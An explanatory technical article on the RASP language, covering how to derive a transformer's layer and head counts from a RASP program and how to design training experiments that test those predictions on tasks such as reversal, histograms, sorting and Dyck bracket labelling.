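# Predicting a transformer's depth and head count from a RASP program, and testing the prediction in training

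## RASP, the transformer parts it stands for, and the claim about size

A transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence into another by passing it through a fixed stack of layers. Today's large language models are transformers. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations stand for the parts of a transformer. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, have a well-studied abstract counterpart in the finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states. Transformers had no such counterpart, so Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

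A RASP program describes an algorithm using operations that each match a part of a transformer. We can therefore read off from the program how many layers and attention heads are enough to run the algorithm. We can then train a transformer of that size on examples of the task and see whether it learns.

### The transformer encoder

RASP models the transformer encoder, which takes in a whole input at once and returns one output for every input position. (In a decoder, the variant that generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.) *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), a survey Weiss co-wrote, gives the standard definition.

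The input is a string of tokens, which are single characters in all the tasks below. The network first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers), which is the sum of one vector for the token's identity and one for its position. Without the position vector, an encoder would treat "abc" and "cba" as the same collection of letters.

An attention head moves information between positions. From the vector at each position $i$ the head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using matrices that training has set. It multiplies the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one:

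$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the whole formula is called softmax. The head computes the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and applies a final linear map to get its output at position $i$. For an input of $n$ tokens, the weights form an $n \times n$ table called the head's attention pattern, in which row $i$ shows how much position $i$ draws from each position. A layer usually has several heads, which work in parallel, and it adds their results together.

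A feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), follows the attention heads. It applies the same function to the vector at each position, without access to any other position. The heads and the MLP both add their results to the existing vector, so earlier results can remain available to later layers. A normalisation step also rescales the vectors.

The layers run in order, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The heads in a layer run in parallel, so no head can use what another head in the same layer gathers. An algorithm therefore needs at least two layers if one transfer of information depends on the result of an earlier one. The number of layers does not grow with the input, so an encoder cannot repeat a step until some condition holds.

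### The language

A RASP computation on an input of length $n$ involves only sequences of length $n$ and true/false matrices of size $n \times n$. It starts from two sequences: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions counted from zero. For the input "hello" these are [h, e, l, l, o] and [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

An elementwise operation computes a value separately at each position. On "hello", `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and `tokens == "l"` gives [F, F, T, T, F].

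The operation `select` compares positions in pairs. It takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equal to" or "less than", and it returns a matrix, the selector, with T wherever the comparison holds. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the comparison "key less than query", the selector is:

| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **query 1** | T | F | F |
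| **query 2** | T | T | F |
| **query 3** | T | T | T |

Each row of a selector belongs to one position and marks the positions it reads from. The `aggregate` operation takes a selector and a sequence of values and, for each row, averages the values in the selected columns. Suppose each position selects itself and all earlier positions, and the values are [10, 20, 30]. The first row selects only 10. The second selects 10 and 20, which average to 15, and the third selects all three, which average to 20. The result is [10, 15, 20].

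A row without any T yields a default value, such as 0. A row with exactly one T passes the selected value through unchanged, so `aggregate` can move letters as well as numbers. The program for reversing a string relies on this:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On "hey", where `length` is 3, position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself and position 2 selects position 0. Each row of `flip` has a single T, and the output is "yeh". Strictly speaking, names such as `tokens` and `flip` stand for functions that produce a sequence or a matrix when given an input, so the same two lines reverse a string of any length.

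`aggregate` averages values instead of adding them, so counting requires another operation. If a sequence has 1 at every "a" and 0 elsewhere, averaging it over all positions gives the fraction of the input that is "a". To get counts, Weiss and colleagues provide `selector_width`, which is built from `select` and `aggregate` and returns the number of T's in each row of a selector.

The limits of the language copy the limits of the encoder. Only `aggregate` carries a value from one position to another. A selector settles each pair of positions by looking at that pair alone. There are no loops whose length depends on the input. The parts line up as follows:

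| RASP | Transformer encoder |
|---|---|
| `tokens` and `indices` | token and position vectors at the input |
| elementwise operation | feed-forward network |
| selector | attention pattern |
| `aggregate` | the weighted average that a head computes |
| select-aggregate pair | one attention head |

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) call the match between RASP and the transformer's parts rough, but it was close enough for them to write a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. They compiled programs for every task in the 2021 RASP paper, after altering a few to suit the compiler.

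The network that RASP describes is still an idealised one. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, list three strong assumptions behind it:

- Attention spreads evenly over the selected positions and gives the others exactly zero weight. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a real head can only come close.
- Any comparison of two values can serve as a selector. In a real head the scores have to come from multiplying query and key vectors.
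- The feed-forward network can compute any function at all. The usual defence is a theorem that a large enough MLP can approximate any function of a very broad class.

The even-spreading assumption is probably the mildest, since earlier research had found that trained transformers often learn attention of roughly this shape. The assumption that feed-forward networks are "large enough" leaves more unspecified, because it gives no size. Weiss and colleagues note that RASP does not indicate how wide a network's vectors must be. Yang and Chiang also point out that RASP leaves out the normalisation step, which affects what a transformer can compute. A program can therefore show that some number of layers and heads is enough only for an idealised transformer, whose vectors and feed-forward networks are as large as they need to be. Experiments are needed to find out whether a transformer of ordinary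 width can learn the task with that many layers and heads.

### The eight tasks

Weiss and colleagues ran their experiments on eight tasks. In each task, the output is as long as the input and every position has one right answer. Four of the tasks use a BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token, a fixed symbol at the start of every input, written here as §.

| Task | What the output contains | Input | Output |
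|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | the input backwards | `abc` | `cba` |
| Histogram with BOS | for each token, how often it occurs in the input | `§aba` | §, 2, 1, 2 |
| Histogram without BOS | the same | `aba` | 2, 1, 2 |
| Double histogram | for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does | `§abbc` | §, 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| Sort | the tokens in alphabetical order | `§cba` | `§abc` |
| Most frequent | the distinct tokens from most to least frequent, then padding | `§abbccddd` | `§dbca§§§§` |
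| Dyck-1 prefix labelling | a label for each prefix, one bracket type | `()())` | P, T, P, T, F |
| Dyck-2 prefix labelling | a label for each prefix, two bracket types | `([)]` | P, P, F, F |

The two histogram tasks differ only in whether the input starts with §. A program can use that fixed, neutral position as a reference point for counting, and without it the program needs an extra head.

The double histogram gives each letter the number of distinct letters that occur as often as it does. In `§abbc`, a and c occur once each, so both get a 2. Only b occurs twice, so each b gets a 1. In the most-frequent example, d comes first with three occurrences, b and c tie at two and keep the order in which they first appeared, and a comes last. The padding symbol § fills the four places left after the four distinct letters.

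Dyck-1 is the language of correctly balanced strings with one type of bracket, and Dyck-2 is the same with two types. Prefix labelling assigns a label after every symbol. The label is T if the prefix is balanced, P if it is not balanced but more symbols could make it so, and F if no further symbols could. In `()())` the last bracket has no open bracket to close, so its label is F. With one bracket type, it is enough to track how many brackets are open and whether that number has ever gone below zero, but two types require more information. The string `([)]` has the right number of each bracket and never closes more than it has opened, yet it fails at the third symbol, where a round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. The properly nested `([])` would get P, P, P, T.

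### The claim

Each `aggregate` in a program becomes an attention head, and it must sit in a later layer than any `aggregate` whose result it uses. We can use these rules to work out the program's compiled size $(L, H)$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the largest number of heads in any one layer. The claim is that if a RASP program of compiled size $(L, H)$ solves a task, then a transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer can also solve it.

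An early check of RASP's layer and head counts used a transformer that Bhattamishra and colleagues designed by hand in 2020. It handles a looser bracket language in which different types may interleave, so `([)]` counts as balanced. Weiss and colleagues wrote the same solution in RASP, and the program compiled to two layers and three heads in total, the same size as the hand-made design.

Weiss and colleagues word the general claim less consistently. In the abstract, they write that a program implies "a maximum number of heads and layers necessary to encode a task". In the conclusion, they write that one can infer "the minimum number of layers and maximum number of heads required to realise it", where "it" refers to the program. The maximum in the abstract is an upper bound on what the task requires, not a limit on the size of a model that can do it. The minimum in the conclusion applies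 to a network that carries out the program's steps as written. Such a network needs at least three layers for a chain of three dependent `aggregate` steps, but another program for the same task may have a shorter chain.

Finding the length of the input is a small example of this. Weiss's tutorial slides of March 2025, also titled *Thinking Like Transformers*, contain two programs for it. The first uses two layers. In one layer, each position checks whether there is a next position, which identifies the last position, and in the other, every position fetches the last position's index. The second program uses one layer, in which every position averages a sequence containing a single 1 and otherwise zeros over the whole input. The average is $1/n$, and inverting it gives $n$. Someone who knew only the first program would be wrong to conclude that the task needs two layers.

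The argument therefore supports the abstract's reading that a program sets an upper bound on the size a task requires. A lower bound, a size below which no transformer of some stated kind can do the task, needs a proof that covers every possible program, not just one. In their experiments, Weiss and colleagues call the compiled size an upper bound and separately examine whether it is tight, meaning that no smaller size works. Later papers mostly follow them. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) calls the counts theoretical upper bounds, and *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) ties them to what it takes to execute the program.

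The compiler can also add unnecessary layers, because Lindner and colleagues assign operations to layers by rules of thumb that give a correct arrangement but not always the most compact one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need. A task also may not have a single smallest transformer, because size includes both the number of layers and the number of heads in each, and fewer layers might be enough if each had more heads.

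The terms "upper bound" and "lower bound" can also mislead, because much of the theoretical literature uses them for power instead of size. Strobl and colleagues use "lower bound" for a result about what transformers can do and "upper bound" for a result about what they cannot do. A RASP program therefore gives an upper bound on size and, in their usage, a lower bound on power.

RASP appeals to people who study trained networks because it turns a guess about which algorithm a model might use into a prediction about size, which training can contradict. The guess needs such a test because a proof that transformers can carry out RASP-like computations does not show that trained ones do so in a form people can read, as Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) stress in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*.

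## Counting the layers and heads a RASP program needs

The compiled size $(L, H)$ of a program depends on how its `aggregate` steps build on one another. Every value in a program has a depth: the largest number of `aggregate` steps on any path from the inputs to that value. Three rules determine it:

- The inputs `tokens` and `indices`, and constants such as 1, have depth 0.
- An elementwise result has the depth of its deepest input: $d(f(x_1, \dots, x_m)) = \max_i d(x_i)$.
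- An `aggregate` has one more than the deepest of its selector's keys $k$, its selector's queries $q$ and the values $v$ that it averages: $d = 1 + \max(d(k), d(q), d(v))$.

If a selector joins several comparisons with `and` or `or`, the maximum covers the keys and queries of all of them. Elementwise operations add no depth because the feed-forward network after the heads in each layer can process their output.

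The number of layers $L$ is the depth of the output. To find $H$, we place each `aggregate` in the layer that matches its depth and count the distinct selectors in each layer. The largest count is $H$. We count selectors instead of `aggregate` steps because Weiss and colleagues let steps in the same layer share a head if they use the same selector. A real head can do this because it averages whole vectors, so the same attention weights can average different quantities stored in different entries.

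In reversal, for example, the selector matches `indices` against `length - indices - 1`. Since `length` is not an input, the program computes it with one `aggregate`, which gives it depth 1. Subtracting `indices` and 1 is elementwise, so the depth stays at 1. The `aggregate` that moves the letters uses the result as its query, so it has depth 2. On "hey", the first layer gives every position the length, 3, and the second layer's head uses it to select the position to read. Each layer has one selector, so the compiled size is (2, 1).

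### Counting with averages

Most of the other programs count with `selector_width`, which builds on the one-layer program for `length`. In `length`, position 0 contributes a 1 and every other position contributes a 0, so the reciprocal of the average is the number of positions in the row. This works because every row includes position 0, but the rows of other selectors may not.

Weiss and colleagues therefore add position 0 to every row and correct for it afterwards. Let $w$ be the number of positions that the original selector picks in some row, and let $z$ be 1 if position 0 is one of them and 0 if not. After the addition, the row has $w + 1 - z$ positions. Averaging a sequence with a 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere gives

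$$\frac{1}{w + 1 - z}.$$

The feed-forward network inverts this and subtracts 1, leaving $w - z$. To find $z$, the program uses a second selector, which keeps position 0 only in the rows where the original selector picked it. Adding $z$ then gives the width $w$.

For the histogram task, the original selector picks all positions with the same token. On `aba`, without a BOS token, the calculation runs as follows:

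| | a (position 0) | b (position 1) | a (position 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positions with the same token | 0, 2 | 1 | 0, 2 |
| after adding position 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| first head's average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| inverted, minus 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second head's result, $z$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| count | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first head gives 1/2 at all three positions, although the correct counts differ, because position 0 was already in the row for each a but was an extra for b. Distinguishing these cases at the position holding b requires the token at position 0, and retrieving it takes another head. Both heads work directly from the inputs, so they fit in the same layer and the compiled size is (1, 2).

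With a BOS token, position 0 always holds §, which the program never wants to count. The desired number is then $w - z$, and the first head alone provides it:

| | a (position 1) | b (position 2) | a (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positions with the same token | 1, 3 | 2 | 1, 3 |
| after adding position 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 1, 3 |
| head's average | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| inverted, minus 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

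This version compiles to (1, 1).

One way to implement the second head, used in Weiss and colleagues' tutorial slides, is to have every position fetch the token at position 0. An elementwise comparison with the position's own token then shows whether the correction applies. The slides also mention another way to build the histogram, in which only the first occurrence of each token sends a 1. On `aba`, the first a and the b send a 1 and the last a sends a 0, so the average is 1/2 for a and 1 for b, and inverting these gives the counts 2 and 1. This program needs no BOS token or correction, but it must find the first occurrences before it can average, so its size is (2, 1) by the rules above. The task therefore has one program with two heads in one layer and another with one head in each of two layers, and neither program is smaller in both layers and heads per layer.

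Some programs can count without `selector_width`. If each position selects itself and everything before it, position $i$ selects $i + 1$ positions, so the width follows from the index. A single head averages a sequence of 1's and 0's over the selected positions, and multiplying that average by $i + 1$ gives the number of 1's so far. The bracket programs count this way.

### The size of each program

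The rules give these sizes for the programs that Weiss and colleagues wrote:

| Task | Heads in each layer, in order | Compiled size $(L, H)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1, 1 | (2, 1) |
| Histogram with BOS | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Histogram without BOS | 2 | (1, 2) |
| Double histogram | 2, 1 | (2, 2) |
| Sort | 1, 1 | (2, 1) |
| Most frequent | 2, 1, 1 | (3, 2) |
| Dyck-1 prefix labelling | 1, 1 | (2, 1) |
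| Dyck-2 prefix labelling, RASP as defined | 1, 2, 1, 1 | (4, 2) |
| Dyck-2 prefix labelling, with `select_best` | 1, 1, 1 | (3, 1) |

Because $H$ is the maximum number of heads in any layer, a transformer of the compiled size can have more heads than the program uses. The most-frequent program uses four heads, but its compiled size of three layers with two heads each gives six. Several of the tasks also have shorter programs.

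The double histogram program first finds how often each letter occurs. It also marks the first occurrence of each letter, so that it can count letters instead of positions. To find first occurrences, each position selects earlier positions with the same letter and averages the constant 1 over them, with 0 as the default. A result of 0 means the letter has not appeared before. In the second layer, each position uses `selector_width` to count the first occurrences whose frequency matches its own.

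Here is the whole computation on `§baabc`, where a and b both occur twice and c occurs once:

| | § (0) | b (1) | a (2) | a (3) | b (4) | c (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1, head 1:** same token, plus position 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 5 |
| average | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| frequency (inverted, minus 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Layer 1, head 2:** same token, earlier | none | none | none | 2 | 1 | none |
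| first occurrence? | T | T | T | F | F | T |
| **Layer 2, head 1:** first occurrence with same frequency, plus position 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 5 |
| average | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| output (inverted, minus 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A final elementwise step can replace the 0 at position 0 with §. The two heads in the first layer cannot merge because they have different selectors. Neither can move to the second layer, because the selector there uses both of their results, comparing frequencies and checking for first occurrences. The size is therefore (2, 2), with three of the four heads in use.

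Sorting also takes two steps. In the first layer, each position finds where its token belongs by counting the tokens that come before it in the alphabet, plus any equal tokens earlier in the input. For the letters in `§bab`, the counts are 1, 0 and 2. Adding 1 to make room for § gives target positions 2, 1 and 3. In the second layer, each output position selects the input position whose target matches its own index and copies the token, which produces `§abb`. With a BOS token, the count takes one head in the first layer and the move takes one in the second, so the size is (2, 1).

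The most-frequent program combines the previous two. Its first layer matches the double histogram's, with one head for frequencies and one for first occurrences. An elementwise step uses these to compute a sorting key for each position and replaces repeated letters with §. The sorting program then runs on these keys and adds two layers of one head each, for a size of (3, 2). Frequent letters should come first and repeats last, but the published code gives frequent letters larger keys and its sorting function puts small keys first, so as printed it would sort in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of the keys fixes this without changing the size, because the change is elementwise.

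### The bracket programs

For Dyck-1, each position counts the opening and closing brackets up to and including itself, then subtracts the closing count from the opening count to get its balance. On `()())` the balances are 1, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The two counts are separate `aggregate` steps, but both use the selector "this position and everything before it", so they share one head. In the second layer, each position uses the same selector to check whether the balance has been negative anywhere so far. If it has, the label is F. Otherwise the label is T for a balance of 0 and P for a positive balance, so the labels for `()())` are P, T, P, T, F. Heads in different layers cannot merge, even with the same selector, so the program needs two layers with one head each, a size of (2, 1).

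For Dyck-2, the program must also check that each closing bracket has the same type as the opening bracket it closes. It finds that opening bracket by nesting level, which is the balance just after an opening bracket or just before a closing one, so paired brackets have the same level. But several pairs can share a level. In `()[)`, all four brackets are at level 1. The last bracket must read only from the `[`, because a selector that also picked the first `(` would average the two tokens into a meaningless value.

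In RASP as Weiss and colleagues define it, the program settles this by numbering the brackets at each level from left to right. A closing bracket belongs with the opening bracket whose number is one lower than its own:

| | ( | ) | [ | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1:** balance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| nesting level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Layer 2:** number within the level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Layer 3:** opening bracket found | – | ( | – | [ |
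| **Layer 4:** label | P | T | P | F |

The numbering takes two heads because it uses `selector_width` without a BOS token. The third layer fetches the opening bracket, and an elementwise comparison shows that `[` and `)` do not match. The fourth layer checks whether any mismatch or negative balance has occurred so far. The compiled size is (4, 2).

The inputs in the training experiments also contained a neutral, non-bracket symbol. The printed program would number that symbol along with the brackets, so for the closing bracket in `(a)` it would check the position of the a for an opening bracket, find none, and produce an F. Giving neutral symbols their own level fixes this, and is also an elementwise change.

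Weiss and colleagues shorten the program with `select_best`, an operation that RASP does not have. It takes a selector and a matrix of numerical scores, and in each row it keeps only the selected position with the highest score. If the score is the position index, a closing bracket can select all earlier opening brackets at its level and keep the last one. In `()[)`, the final bracket selects positions 0 and 2 and keeps position 2. The program no longer needs the numbering, which removes a layer with two heads and reduces the size to (3, 1). They use this size as their prediction for Dyck-2 in their experiments.

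The justification for `select_best` is that real attention uses numerical scores, while RASP's selectors reduce them to true and false. Softmax gives the largest weight to the highest score, and if the scores are far enough apart, nearly all the weight goes to one position, as `select_best` describes. A transformer could therefore plausibly perform this operation, but the prediction of (3, 1) comes from an extended version of RASP, and the original version gives (4, 2) for the same task.

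### Conventions that change the count

The BOS token has the largest effect of these conventions. If we remove it from the tasks that have one and use the two-head version of `selector_width`, sorting goes from (2, 1) to (2, 2), the double histogram from (2, 2) to (2, 3) and the most-frequent program from (3, 2) to (3, 3). Adding a BOS token to the four-layer Dyck-2 program reduces it from (4, 2) to (4, 1). The number of layers stays the same in every case.

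The BOS token also helps when a selector picks no positions, as happens four times in the second head of the double histogram. RASP returns a default value in that case, but softmax weights always add up to one, so a real head must attend to at least one position. Partly for this reason, Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, requires a BOS token, and its heads attend to it whenever the selector picks no other position.

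Merging matters most for the bracket tasks. Without it, the opening and closing counts would each need a head, and Dyck-1 would have size (2, 2). A programmer could also avoid the second head by averaging a single sequence with 1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket, so here the merging rule only keeps the head count from depending on how the program is written.

The head count can also depend on whether `length` is included. `length` is built into RASP, but computing it takes a head. Weiss and colleagues count that head for reversal, which would otherwise have size (1, 1). They appear to leave it out for the looser bracket language, where they report three heads in total, matching the transformer designed by hand. That program uses `length` to find the last position, so including the head for `length` gives four heads, two in each layer.

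A further convention concerns how complicated a comparison one head may evaluate. RASP allows any combination of comparisons in a single selector. The selector for sorting, for example, picks tokens that are "smaller, or equal and earlier". Lindner and colleagues examined what happens when a real head tries to combine two comparisons by adding their scores, where each comparison contributes 1 if it holds and 0 if not:

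- "And" works. Positions where both comparisons hold score 2 and all others score at most 1. Tracr multiplies scores by 100 by default, so softmax gives almost all the weight to the positions with 2.
- "Or" does not work. Positions where one comparison holds should get the same weight as positions where both hold, but they score 1 instead of 2, and the same multiplication removes almost all their weight.

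Lindner and colleagues prove that, when the two comparisons use separate inputs, no other choice of scores makes "or" work, except for some very restricted comparisons. A feed-forward network can avoid the problem by first combining the inputs into pairs, so that a single comparison of pairs is enough. This requires a much wider vector, because the number of possible pairs is the product of the numbers of values the inputs can take.

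This affected Tracr's version of sorting, which avoids the combined selector by adding a small multiple of the position to each key. Equal tokens then get slightly different keys, so one comparison is enough. In the compiled model, a feed-forward network does the addition. Since every layer begins with attention, the first layer's attention is unused, and the two steps of sorting follow in the next two layers. Tracr thus uses three layers where the rules above predict two.

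The same thing happens in a simpler program, which computes the fraction of tokens up to each position that are "x". It has a single `aggregate`, so its depth is 1, but Tracr compiles it to two layers. In the first layer, the attention is idle and the feed-forward network marks the x's. In the second, the attention averages the marks and the feed-forward network is idle. The depth rules are based on the assumption that the input vectors can already contain the marks, which is reasonable because whether a token is "x" depends only on the token. In all eight tasks, the elementwise values that the first layer uses depend on the token alone or the position alone, so token and position vectors can supply them.

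Even when two compilers agree on what each component does, they can schedule the components differently. Tracr turns the program into a graph and finds the longest path from the input to each operation, which gives an upper limit on the layer it needs. It then uses rules of thumb to put operations that can run in parallel into the same layer. A compiled program that computes two such fractions, one for opening and one for closing brackets, has as many layers as a program that computes one. Finding the smallest arrangement is in general a combinatorial optimisation problem, which Lindner and colleagues chose not to solve exactly. This causes the surplus layers that *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes as common in Tracr's output. The number of layers in a compiled model is therefore a poor measure of the program's depth.

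Scheduling can also affect $H$. The depth rules place each `aggregate` in the earliest possible layer, but if its result isn't needed until later, moving it to a later layer with fewer heads could reduce $H$. None of the programs in the table allows this, because in every layer with two heads, the next layer or the output uses both results.

The counts apply to encoders. Lindner and colleagues note that RASP's program for `length` gives wrong answers in a decoder because it has to read from later positions. The reversal program uses `length`, so it fails too. A program that reads only backwards, such as the one for the fraction of x's, still works, and the decoder automatically restricts attention to earlier positions. In C-RASP, a later variant of RASP built on counting, depth corresponds exactly to a defined class of transformers, but the depth in the rules above has no such guarantee.

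### What the count leaves out

Two tasks with the same compiled size can need vectors of different widths. For example, the four-layer Dyck-2 program by Weiss and colleagues works for any number of bracket types if we extend its list of pairs. Its compiled size stays at (4, 2), but a real network would need vectors wide enough to represent every type.

Tracr shows how much the width can vary for one program. It usually gives each possible value its own entry in the vector, including one for every position in the input, so a longer maximum input requires a wider network. For the program that computes the fraction of x's, the compiled vectors have 14 entries, 12 of which hold the input. Lindner and colleagues then trained a compression of these vectors and found that 6 entries were enough to perform essentially as well. The compression did not change the number of layers or heads.

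The size of the feed-forward networks is missing too. In `selector_width`, a feed-forward network has to turn $1/(w + 1)$ into $w$, which RASP treats as one elementwise operation. Tracr approximates such functions by dividing the range of inputs into intervals and assigning an output to each, so more possible counts require more intervals and a larger network. An operation with two inputs can need an even larger network, because Tracr's construction for categorical inputs represents every pair of values separately.

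The layer and head count also assumes that the network can distinguish nearby numbers. With a BOS token, a letter that occurs 99 times produces an average of 1/100, and one that occurs 100 times produces 1/101, a difference of about 0.0001. The attention weights must be even enough, and the feed-forward network precise enough, to preserve that difference. Short inputs require far less precision, since counts of 1 and 2 produce 1/2 and 1/3, but the program's compiled size is the same in both cases.

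## Designing the training test and reading its outcomes

Weiss and colleagues trained models at their programs' compiled sizes to see whether those sizes were enough, and trained smaller models to see whether the predicted sizes were larger than necessary.

### The 2021 protocol

For a program of compiled size $(L, H)$, Weiss and colleagues trained models of up to four sizes:

| Size | Double histogram | Reverse | What changes |
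|---|---|---|---|
| $(L, H)$ | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | nothing: this is the predicted size |
| $(L, H-1)$ | (2, 1) | – | each layer loses a head |
| $(L-1, H)$ | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | the model loses a layer |
| $(L-1, 2H)$ | (1, 4) | (1, 2) | the model loses a layer, and the other layers get twice the heads |

They skipped sizes with no layers or no heads, so the histogram with BOS, at (1, 1), has no smaller version to test.

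The last size doubles the heads in each remaining layer, because removing a layer also removes its heads. If a one-layer model with two heads fails at the double histogram, the cause could be the missing layer or having two heads in total instead of four. Doubling the heads per layer keeps the total at least as high as in the full model.

The heads in a layer split the embedding vector, so doubling the heads halves the number of entries each one gets. At width 256, going from two heads to four reduces each head's share from 128 entries to 64. Weiss and colleagues therefore doubled the embedding width in the model with doubled heads, which restores the 128 entries but also makes the model bigger. A layer with embedding width $d$ and feed-forward width $f$ has about $4d^2 + 2df$ weights, which comes to 1.05 million for two layers at the original width and at least 1.57 million for one layer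 at the doubled width. If the wide one-layer model still fails, the cause is probably not a shortage of heads or weights. If it succeeds where $(L-1, H)$ failed, we can't tell whether the extra heads or the extra width made the difference.

The other settings were the same for all tasks, apart from the alphabet:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Embedding width | 256 (512 for $(L-1, 2H)$) |
| Feed-forward width | 512 |
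| Training | 100 passes through the data, with the Adam optimiser and no dropout |
| Runs | 4 per task and size, from learning rates 0.0003 and 0.0001 and decay rates 0.98 and 0.99 |
| Input length | 0 to 100 |
| Sequences | 50,000 for training, 1,000 for validation, 1,000 for testing |
| Alphabet, without BOS | 100 symbols for reversal and sorting, 3 for Dyck-1, 5 for Dyck-2, 26 for the rest |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the decay rate sets how quickly those steps shrink. Weiss and colleagues drew input lengths and symbols uniformly at random, except in the bracket tasks. In a random bracket string, a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket soon appears, and every label after that is F, so they favoured strings that stay valid for longer.

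They reported the best of the four runs when testing whether $(L, H)$ is enough, and the average when comparing sizes. Where they define accuracy, they define it as the share of output tokens that the model gets right.

### What each outcome supports

If one trained model does the task, its size is enough. A failed run is much weaker evidence that the size is too small, since other weights of the same size might have worked.

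| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| $(L, H)$ succeeds | The predicted size is enough for inputs like those tested | Whether the model carries out the program, and whether a smaller one would do |
| $(L, H)$ fails | Training did not reach a solution with these settings | Whether suitable weights exist at this width |
| A smaller size succeeds | The program was not the shortest solution for these inputs | Whether the shorter solution also works on longer inputs or larger alphabets |
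| $(L, H)$ succeeds and all smaller sizes fail | The prediction may be tight | Whether the smaller sizes cannot do the task or training missed a solution |
| $(L-1, H)$ fails and $(L-1, 2H)$ succeeds | Extra heads or extra width can make up for a layer | Which of the two did |
| Every size fails | Very little about the size the task needs | Whether the data, the training settings or the width caused the failure |

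When a model does badly on the test, its training accuracy helps explain why. If that is also low, the model has not fitted its training examples, whereas if it is high, the model has learned something that does not carry over to the test. The published code for the 2021 experiments, tech-srl's *rasp-exps* (2021), prints training and test accuracy for each model.

Training can miss solutions that exist. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) introduced a RASP-like language with its own compiler and used it to write programs for parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1's. One program passes a running parity along the string, one position per layer, and its compiled model was right on every test input. They then trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 symbols. A model with enough layers and shared weights could in principle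 have learned the same method, but none of the trained models handled strings with more 1's than they had seen in training.

### Choices that change the verdict

Anything that makes success harder gives a stricter test of whether the predicted size is enough. It also gives a weaker test of whether a smaller model could succeed, because the smaller models then fail more easily.

At the predicted size, the average across runs is a stricter test than the best run, although one good run is enough to show sufficiency. The best run is the stricter test of tightness, because a single success at a smaller size disproves the claim. An average can hide that success, since 75% might mean four mediocre runs, or three perfect runs and one complete failure. The averages in the 2021 size comparison also mix learning rates, so one badly chosen rate could lower the figure for a size that works.

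The number of runs matters for a similar reason. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained 200 models of each size on addition and 250 on counting from one number up to another, changing only the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. When they tested the models on longer inputs, the results at many sizes clustered into successes and failures. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. Across their experiments, some runs succeeded at sizes well below the sizes where most runs did, so a single run per size would tend to overestimate the size a task requires.

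Four runs are too few to detect a size at which only some runs succeed. If a quarter of runs would succeed, four runs will all fail with probability $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%. With 95% confidence, four failures in four runs rule out only success rates above about 53%, while 200 failures in 200 runs rule out rates above about 1.5%. More runs make a claim of tightness harder to sustain, but they make the test of the predicted size stricter only if we require most runs to succeed. Because the four runs in 2021 all had different settings, we can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the learning rate.

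Sequence accuracy is stricter than token accuracy, and the gap can be large. Suppose every output has 100 positions and a model gets 99% of all tokens right. If there is one error in each output, its sequence accuracy is 0%. If the errors all fall in a few outputs, it can be as high as 99%. Token accuracy gives smaller models more credit, so it is the stricter test of tightness, but it can also make a model that almost never completes the task look close to succeeding. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) report both measures for transformers restricted to RASP-like operations in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, and find large gaps on some tasks.

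Token accuracy also needs a baseline, because a model can score well without doing the task. For reversal with 100 symbols, blind guessing gets about 1% right. The most-frequent task is much more forgiving. A random string of $n$ letters from an alphabet of 26 contains on average $26\,(1 - (25/26)^n)$ distinct letters, which is about 25.5 for $n = 100$, and padding fills the rest of the output. With the 2021 input lengths, a model that wrote § everywhere would get about 62% of tokens right. We can correct for this by rescaling an accuracy $a$ against the guesser's accuracy $g$:

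$$\frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

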